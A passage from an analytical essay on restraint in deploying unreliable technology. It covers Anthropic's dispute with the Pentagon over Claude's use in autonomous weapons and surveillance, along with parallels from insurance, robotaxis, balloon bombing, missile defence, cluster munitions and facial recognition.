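The company's chief executive gave both reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

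The surveillance objection concerns what AI can do, so it grows stronger as AI improves. Amodei accepted that the weapons objection, which concerns reliability, grows weaker. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not take up the offer. Anthropic was proposing restraint until the models were reliable enough, much as Ronald Arkin does with his moratorium.

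The two reasons overlapped a little. Amodei also argued that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be an error rather than an abuse. The emails appear in Judge Rita Lin's history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

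Both limits had been in Anthropic's military contracts from the start, so the company was keeping existing restrictions rather than reacting to a new failure. The limits were only promises by the military. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. Amodei based his judgement on the company's training and testing of Claude, but his statement gave no failure rate that an outsider could check.

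### The case for "all lawful purposes"

In January Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. The argument for the clause is democratic as well as military. AFPI, a think tank allied with President Trump, says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is embedded in military systems. Voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but not a company's chief executive. A supplier with worse judgement than Anthropic's could also claim the same right to set terms.

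The Pentagon's own complaint about reliability was that Anthropic, Claude's maker, might stop it from working. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep running. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

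Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If it could, a commander would have good reason to reject the model, as with a missile that its manufacturer might switch off in flight. Concern about Anthropic's control is more reasonable for future versions, which the company would train.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by another Anthropic executive, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth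 was treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Days later he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Amodei had said the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

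### The terms that others accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its published terms allow use for all lawful purposes and say its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is narrower than Anthropic's because the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and Hegseth can change the policy.

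OpenAI added a technical limit by offering its models only through the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach the models, so they are impractical for weapons that must operate without a connection, regardless of what the law or a contract allows. The military could still use the models to choose targets before a drone takes off. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

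Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" standard a few days before the ban. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that people using Project Maven could use both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by September. No other large supplier appears to have given up military business because it thought its models too unreliable for weapons.

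Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. In March, a group from both companies filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in court, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These employees formed a coalition for restraint across rival firms, but the letter asked for both refusals together, so it can't show which argument persuaded them.

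### Whether the reliability argument won more allies

The best sign that the Pentagon was nearly ready to accept the limit on weapons comes from Amodei's leaked memo. He wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. If his account is right, the talks failed over surveillance.

This is one side's account, from a memo whose tone Amodei later apologised for. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here", which supports the claim that little still divided them but doesn't show which issue remained. The offer also would not prove that the reliability argument had persuaded anyone. The Pentagon may have had a strong interest in bulk data and no plans to put Claude in charge of a weapon, in which case it was conceding the limit that mattered less to it.

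Anthropic's supporters in court included retired senior officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and Catholic theologians. AFPI says it filed the only brief on the government's side in the Washington appeals court. But the lawsuits were mainly about whether the government had punished a company unlawfully. A trade association has reason to fear a blacklist whether or not it worries about drones, so the number of supporters is poor evidence that they agreed with Anthropic about either use.

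Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism and had designated it without a proper basis. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the claim that the government could not trust the company. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so although her ruling protects a company that says its AI is too unreliable for weapons, it does not stop the Pentagon from using unreliable AI in them.

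The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case over the second designation in May, and two judges used the unreliability of AI against the company that had warned about it. Judge Gregory Katsas said there was still a concern that the model was "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If nobody can fully check a model, its buyer has to rely more on its maker, and the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

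On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who shapes a product in ways that could deny its use, even with good intentions. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges' evidence was that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million while the company was already campaigning for AI safety, and acted against it only when the talks broke down.

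Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for deliberate subversion, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions, and she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. That threat could discourage other suppliers from admitting a weakness, since an engineer who calls a model unfit for weapons and insists on a limit could get the company blacklisted.

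Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court seems not to have decided on the request by early December.

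### What happened to the military's AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude. In early March it ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

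Several of the BBC's sources disagreed with Michael about the timing and said Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing one is painful. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir runs Maven, so he had an interest in saying the change had gone smoothly.

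Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He also concluded that depending on a single model had been a mistake. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily replace the next one that refuses, so Anthropic's refusal may have made it harder for any one company to impose a limit.

Anthropic showed restraint and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the Pentagon only switched suppliers. In the threshold model, a coalition needs rivals to hold back together, and Anthropic's competitors had much to gain from taking its place. They could do so without believing their own models were more reliable, as long as they accepted terms that left the decision to the customer.

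### Insurers who would not take the risk

An insurer that covers damage done by a chatbot depends on the chatbot being reliable. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims connected with AI. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet, but wanted the option.

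In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for injury, damage and other losses arising from generative AI. Insurers can add them to an ordinary business policy at renewal. Because the exclusions are optional, their introduction does not show how many companies have lost cover.

Insurers gave two main reasons. One was that they could not see how the models reach their answers. An underwriter at the insurer Mosaic told the Financial Times that AI was too much of a black box. The other was that one mistake could produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not losses at 10,000 companies from a fault in one widely used model.

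A calculation shows why the second reason matters. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always get between 70 and 130, so it can charge each company a little over $10,000 and stay solvent. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in it hits them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. Paul Scharre's warning about mass fratricide rests on the same reasoning, applied to drones.

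Insurers are unusually receptive to doubts about rare failures because they cannot set a sensible price for a risk they cannot estimate. They can refuse to cover a product without proving that it is bad, whereas an army can accept an unknown risk because it needs the weapon.

But customers can still use AI despite an exclusion, by carrying the risk themselves, narrowing what the chatbot does, or buying special cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer such cover through a start-up called Armilla. It can pay out when a model becomes less accurate than it was when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. That gives customers a reason to test and repair their models, and helps them deploy the ones that pass.

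An insurer's refusal to cover AI leads directly to restraint only when someone requires the company to have cover. California, for example, requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. A small company that lost its insurance and could not get a bond or raise the money would have to take its cars off the road, even if it was confident in them.

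Insurance puts little pressure on armies, because governments generally pay for their own losses. Weapons makers also have some protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The rule gives a supplier a legal reason to tell the Pentagon that its model is unreliable, but it also reduces the supplier's legal risk if it sells the model after giving that warning.

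### Cruise loses its permit

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Pulling over is a reasonable rule after a minor crash, but the software applied it in the wrong situation.

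On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The department said that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said that Cruise had not at first shown them the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation into the crash. The suspension responded to both a defect and its concealment, so it is hard to say whether an honest company would have lost its permits.

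Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running driverless cars in all its other cities. It recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and estimated that without the correction a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers would have struggled to find such a rare fault before the crash. Regulators could suspend the permits without knowing how often the fault occurred, and leave Cruise to estimate the rate afterward.

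Cruise returned to some roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash had badly damaged the business, but the permanent withdrawal was also a financial decision. Waymo continued to grow, so passengers who wanted a robotaxi could use Waymo instead.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

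Waymo has since faced similar but milder pressure. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

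The state acted on surprising behaviour alone, although Waymo's overall injury record is much better than human drivers'. It restricted the cars only in the setting where they had behaved strangely, and a week later they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet.

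Waymo's nationwide pause went further than California's order required, so part of it was voluntary. But a company that wants permission to operate in many states has good reason to act before the next regulator does. Waymo may also have paused because it couldn't yet explain what its cars had done.

### Voluntary and imposed restraint

| Measure | Who decided | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
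| No Claude in fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Doubts about reliability, kept despite threats from the customer |
| No Claude in mass domestic surveillance | Anthropic | Democratic values and the power of AI |
| Removal of Claude from military systems | The Pentagon | Refusal of a contract term; a change of supplier, not restraint |
| Exclusion of AI claims from policies | Insurers | Unknown and simultaneous losses |
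| Cruise's halt in California | State regulators | A crash and misleading information |
| Cruise's halt elsewhere | Cruise | Loss of the Californian permits two days earlier |
| Waymo's halt on Californian freeways | The state | Surprising behaviour without injuries |
| Waymo's freeway halt elsewhere | Waymo | The Californian ban |

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest example of voluntary restraint among these cases, but it had the least effect on anyone else. The robotaxi companies acted quickly once a regulator made it hard for them to continue. Cruise's cars were off California's roads 22 days after the crash. The experts in Geneva, by contrast, spent three years on a nonbinding text.

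One reason is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a system fails once in 10 trials, and everyone agrees that it should not be used if it fails more than 25 per cent of the time. Neither a critic nor the owner can show with 95 per cent confidence whether the true failure rate is above or below that limit. This uncertainty favours deployment in a debate with an army that wants the weapon, but it keeps the system out of use under a licence that requires the owner to prove safety.

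Licensing also let one agency act on its own concern, without having to convince Cruise's engineers, investors or rivals that the cars were unsafe. The agency could act early because it could restore the permits later if it turned out to be wrong. Every day of the suspension cost Cruise money, which gave the company a strong incentive to find the fault, whereas critics of a military system usually have to keep up the pressure themselves.

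Restricting a service this quickly has drawbacks. If passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway drive themselves instead, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Regulators also depend on what companies tell them, as the Cruise case showed. And a restriction imposed because of a fault gives the company a clear way to resume service once it has fixed the fault.

For weapons, the nearest equivalent to a licence is the senior review under Directive 3000.09, in which the Pentagon approves its own systems. Anthropic's contract terms briefly gave an outsider some power to refuse, but Anthropic was a supplier that depended on the Pentagon's goodwill. California does not risk losing business when it suspends a robotaxi company. Anthropic did when it tried to hold the Pentagon to a limit, because the Pentagon could end the contract.

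## Whether restraint outlasts the defect

If Rosert and Sauer are right about objections based on machines' mistakes, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons should end once its models are reliable enough. AI weapons are too new to test the prediction, but people have held back from using older technologies because the technologies worked badly. Four have a long enough record to show what happened next: bombs dropped from balloons, software for missile defence, cluster munitions and facial recognition.

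### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague to discuss the laws of war. Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and a military sub-commission voted almost unanimously to make it permanent. William Crozier, an American army captain, voted for the permanent ban but changed his mind a week later and proposed a five-year limit.

Crozier argued that the balloons of 1899 could not be steered, carried little, and would drop their bombs "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he did not want to rule out in advance a balloon that could deliver its bombs to the decisive point of a battle, because if somebody invented one, it might shorten wars and spare people away from the fighting. Ronald Arkin later made much the same argument about robots. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* prohibited bombing from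 balloons "for a term of five years", after Russia's delegate tried and failed to get ten.

One delegate, the Dutch general Den Beer Poortugael, raised an objection that more accurate bombs would not have answered. He said that attacks from the sky resembled treachery because nobody could guard against them. But his argument did not decide the length of the ban. Frederick Holls, the American delegation's secretary, insists in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that the delegates acted "for humanitarian reasons alone". Yet he adds that haphazard bombing would have given the attacker no practical advantage, and that the time limit left governments free to use later inventions.

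Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, concludes that governments accepted the ban mainly because balloons were inefficient. He had a reason to read the record that way, because he was arguing more generally that states never give up an effective weapon to their own disadvantage. But the history of balloons supports him, since armies lost almost nothing by giving up such an unreliable weapon. When Austria sent explosives over Venice on small balloons in 1849, the wind blew some of them back over the Austrian lines.

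The ban expired in 1904. By the time of the second Hague conference, in 1907, a French airship had carried the prime minister around Paris for two hours. Delegates voted 29 to 8, with 7 abstentions, for a new ban lasting until the end of a third conference. France, Germany and Russia voted against it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), France was then the leading air power, Germany had a significant fleet of airships and Russia was building one quickly. Britain and the United States, which supported the ban, had almost no military aircraft. Japan abstained, saying it would have to keep perfecting air warfare if the great powers could not agree.

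The new ban applied only while every country in a war had accepted it, so it did not stop the bombing of cities in the First World War. Lawyers from several countries drafted stricter rules for air warfare in 1923, but Royse found five years later that no power had ratified them. In 1942 the US War Department told its forces that the 1907 declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

This is the closest match to Rosert and Sauer's prediction. But the expiry date cannot be the whole explanation, because the same 1899 conference banned shells designed to spread poison gas and set no time limit. No army had a usable gas shell yet, and Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the ban partly because nobody could judge a weapon that did not exist. Germany accepted the ban. In April 1915 it released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than shells, and before long both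 sides were firing gas shells as well. The gas ban had no expiry date, but it also failed once the weapon looked useful in a war that neither side was winning.

The 1907 declaration never formally ended, because the third conference never met. The United States and China are still parties to it, but this had little practical effect while balloons were poor weapons. In 2025, Ukraine used balloons with satellite-navigation triggers to attack Russian oil refineries, and that December some carried attack drones as far as Moscow. In April 2026, a US Air Force lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute recommended that the United States withdraw from the declaration so that it could use such balloons without appearing to break the law.

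### Software that nobody could rehearse

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Its computers would have to detect thousands of missiles, tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons in less than half an hour. David Parnas, a software engineer who had helped write programs for Navy aircraft, joined a Pentagon panel on the system's computing in 1985 and resigned after its first meeting.

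Parnas was hard to dismiss as a critic. The New York Times (1985) reported that he did not object to weapons development in general and still consulted for the Navy. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the essays he submitted with his resignation, Parnas (1985) wrote that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments".

He begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. An engineer who tests a bridge with a light load and a heavy one can be fairly sure how it will behave under the loads in between, because steel bends smoothly. Testing a program doesn't give the same assurance, because one wrong instruction can leave a million cases unaffected and ruin the next, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Large programs become dependable mainly because people correct the failures that appear in use.

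A missile shield could not go through that process. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a rehearsal, the Soviet Union would not reveal its decoys in advance, and the battle would be over before a programmer could fix anything, so the first real test would be a war. Parnas therefore argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, and he did not need to show that it would fail. The statistics of testing support his argument, because even one full rehearsal without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

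Bowyer (2002), a teaching case about the dispute, describes this as a claim that success was impossible in principle, and some computer scientists attacked it for that reason. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but even for a verified program, someone would have had to specify what Soviet decoys would look like.

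The Pentagon's missile defence office preferred the advice of a panel it had appointed from industry, government and universities. The panel, the Eastport Study Group, concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the software was feasible. It criticised contractors for designing the weapons before the software. It wanted a decentralised system, in which many battle stations worked largely on their own, so that engineers could test one station at a time and the failure of a few would not disable the rest.

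Suppose the shield has five layers and each misses a fifth of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, only about 3 warheads in 10,000 get through all five. If every layer misses the same warheads because all five use the same mistaken criteria to identify decoys, 2,000 in 10,000 get through. Decentralisation makes the first result more likely, but only a real attack could show which assumption was right. In *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American, Herbert Lin (1985) warned that reliable software for such a system might be impossible, a conclusion closer to Parnas's.

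Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, formed in California a few years earlier out of concern about computers and nuclear war, took up Parnas's argument. In October 1985 it co-sponsored a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which he faced two members of the Eastport panel. The campaign brought together people who opposed Reagan's nuclear policy and a weapons engineer who said he had no political objection. Physicists who organised a boycott of SDI money at about the same time also combined the two kinds of argument. They stated in their pledge that a shield reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race.

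The campaigners themselves held back, but it is hard to show that they restrained the government. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than the administration requested. Critics also objected to its cost and its conflict with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in 1987 an American Physical Society panel found that laser weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could tell whether they would work. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the programme's goal to stopping a small attack. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the programme and narrowed its purpose. Any of these could have happened even if the software had been easy to check.

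The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors in Alaska and California two years later, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Testers can rehearse that smaller task, and the interceptors have missed in roughly two of every five attempts, but the government deployed them anyway. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Nobody has yet found a way to rehearse a mass nuclear attack. Parnas's objection has therefore outlasted the restraint, the reverse of what Rosert and Sauer expect.

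### A bomblet with a backup fuse

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and stay on the ground, where, like landmines, they kill farmers, children and sometimes soldiers of the army that fired them. The Israeli-designed M85 bomblet had a second fuse that was supposed to destroy it if the first one failed. Manufacturers and governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent of M85s became duds, and the M85 was widely regarded as the best bomblet available.

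By 2007 more than 90 countries were discussing a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. Several wanted an exemption for bomblets with self-destruct fuses, or for any type with a failure rate below a limit such as 1 per cent. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) tested the case for these exemptions against evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired bomblets with self-destruct fuses the year before. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons.

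At the three sites with enough data for a firm conclusion, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent of the M85s had failed. The figures would have been higher if the researchers had included containers that had not opened properly. Conditions had also been generally favourable, so the researchers expected higher failure rates from old stocks fired into soft ground or thick vegetation.

Norway's own trials in 2006 had put the failure rate only slightly above 1 per cent. King and colleagues explain how a careful test could be so misleading. Testers usually fire at hard ground, where the impact fuse nearly always works, so they learn little about the backup. The bomblet also needs spin to arm itself, but more spin meant more duds, and the amount of spin depends on the charge that fires the shell.

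The two fuses could also fail together, because neither could work in a bomblet that never armed. Many of the duds in Lebanon were damaged before they landed, when the shell ejected them, when they collided, or when fragments from another explosion hit them.

Some failure rates looked lower because of how manufacturers defined a failure. One source gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent by leaving out duds that had not armed. King and colleagues reject the distinction because tests showed that rough handling could arm an unarmed dud and set it off.

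Their most durable argument was that nobody could accurately check whether a weapon met the proposed 1 per cent limit, because tests did not predict what happened in combat. Each government and manufacturer would be left to judge its own weapons. The Geneva experts faced a similar problem in 2026 when they considered requiring "adequately" reliable weapons.

The treaty adopted in Dublin in May 2008 sets no permitted failure rate. It bans all cluster munitions except a few types with fewer than ten heavy bomblets, each of which must find and attack a single target and have electronic backups that destroy or disable the bomblet. The exemption is an odd precedent for campaigners against autonomous weapons, since it favours munitions that select their own targets. Britain, which had fired M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, had wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct fuses but agreed in the last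 days of the talks to give them up.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* calls the M85 study pivotal to the negotiations. The organisation published the study and so has an interest in making this claim, but the treaty's wording is consistent with it. The study weakened the case for an exemption, but the coalition already existed. A chronology by Human Rights Watch shows that Norway had suspended its use of cluster munitions in May 2006, pending tests, and that Belgium had banned them in June, before the war in Lebanon began.

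The United States stayed out of the treaty and instead limited how many bomblets could fail to explode, but it abandoned that limit while the defect was still there. In 2008 the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it still had too few weapons that met this standard, so it dropped the deadline. Congress had set a similar limit on exports, and in 2023 President Biden waived it to send Ukraine artillery shells whose dud rate the Pentagon put at up to 2.35 per cent.

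Those shipments also affected the treaty. Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban* (2024) reports that Lithuania began to consider leaving after the shipments started. In July 2024 its parliament voted 103 to 1, with 4 abstentions, to withdraw, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The Red Cross, quoted by Space War, said no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty.

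United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) reproduces the official notice, which is mostly about security. Lithuania had hoped that its neighbours would follow its example, but Russia had stayed outside the treaty, invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there. Lithuania now wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools". In one of the seven paragraphs of reasons, Lithuania says that "significant advancements" have reduced the danger from duds and promises to adopt munitions with better safety mechanisms and self-destruct features.

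Rosert and Sauer warned about this argument from repair, but the repair may not exist. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no cluster munition on sale or in development meaningfully changes the M85 findings. It adds that if only 1 per cent of the bomblets used over southern Lebanon had failed, about 40,000 duds would still have been left. That objection would hold even if bomblets became much more reliable, because it depends as much on their number as on their quality.

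The organisation was slightly more confident than its evidence justified. In early 2026 it advertised for researchers to examine the new bomblets, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Study of the contemporary types of cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms* acknowledges that no independent public analysis of the bomblets' performance in real conditions existed. It also mentions reports that the Pentagon had bought "advanced" cluster munitions, with a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent, from an Israeli state-owned company. The researchers reported that September and, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Mine Action and Disarmament*, found no clear evidence that new technology had overcome the basic humanitarian problems.

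Lithuania thus left because of a threat, and cited an improvement that nobody had independently confirmed. The Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* describes a lack of real public or expert debate before the decision, which may be why the technical claim went into the notice so easily. Better bomblets seem to have been more a justification than a cause. Similarly, Finland has left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although the mines are no better than before at distinguishing a soldier from a child. Norwegian People's Aid's *Landmines* condemns Finland's plan to acquire a million of them.

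By April, only one member had left the coalition, and the treaty had 112 parties, according to a paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). But the treaty does not bind Russia or Ukraine, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals on record.

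### Software that misjudged faces

Software is easier to fix than bomblets, so facial recognition is a closer parallel to military AI. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM.

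The companies quickly released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the audit and added two companies.

| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Public embarrassment had produced repair, and mostly at the companies it had embarrassed.

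Amazon objected, correctly, that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a person, which is what police use the software for. But in December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 programs that compare faces. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Black or Asian as when they were white. The best programs showed much smaller differences, so the fault was not inherent in the technology.

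The companies restricted their facial recognition products in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law based on human rights.

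Microsoft had already repaired almost all of the fault that *Gender Shades* had found in its product, so its pause cannot have been simply a response to that fault. None of the three companies promised to resume sales once its software reached a particular level of accuracy. The audits had helped to turn facial recognition into a dispute about race and policing, and by June 2020 George Floyd's killing had made that dispute hard to ignore. Evidence of unreliability started the argument, but when the companies held back, their reasons had more to do with how police might use accurate software.

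That may be why the pauses outlasted the errors. Amazon extended its own indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft kept its restriction on American police. But in 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that included facial recognition. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. American police could also buy from other companies, so for many departments the pauses meant at most a change of supplier. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that police had used it for nearly a million searches.

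Laws that did not depend on the technology's accuracy lasted longer. San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did the same in June 2020. Boston's police commissioner said he was not interested in the technology until it was 100 per cent accurate. He and the civil liberties groups behind the ban wanted the same thing that summer, but his support could end if the technology became that accurate.

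Virginia wrote such a condition into law. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later it allowed them to use programs that had found the right person at least 98 per cent of the time in a NIST test, with minimal differences between racial groups and between men and women. The 98 per cent figure can mislead because it measures how often a program finds someone who is in the database, not how often it picks out an innocent person when the culprit isn't there.

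The best programs could meet that standard easily. In NIST's tests, the leading program failed to find a matching photograph in 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018, and the rate has kept falling. But police do not always use the best programs. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published tests of the software police used to search their national database. At one setting it produced false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people and 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had earlier ordered a stricter setting to reduce this bias, but reversed the order within weeks, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, even though the fault had not been fixed.

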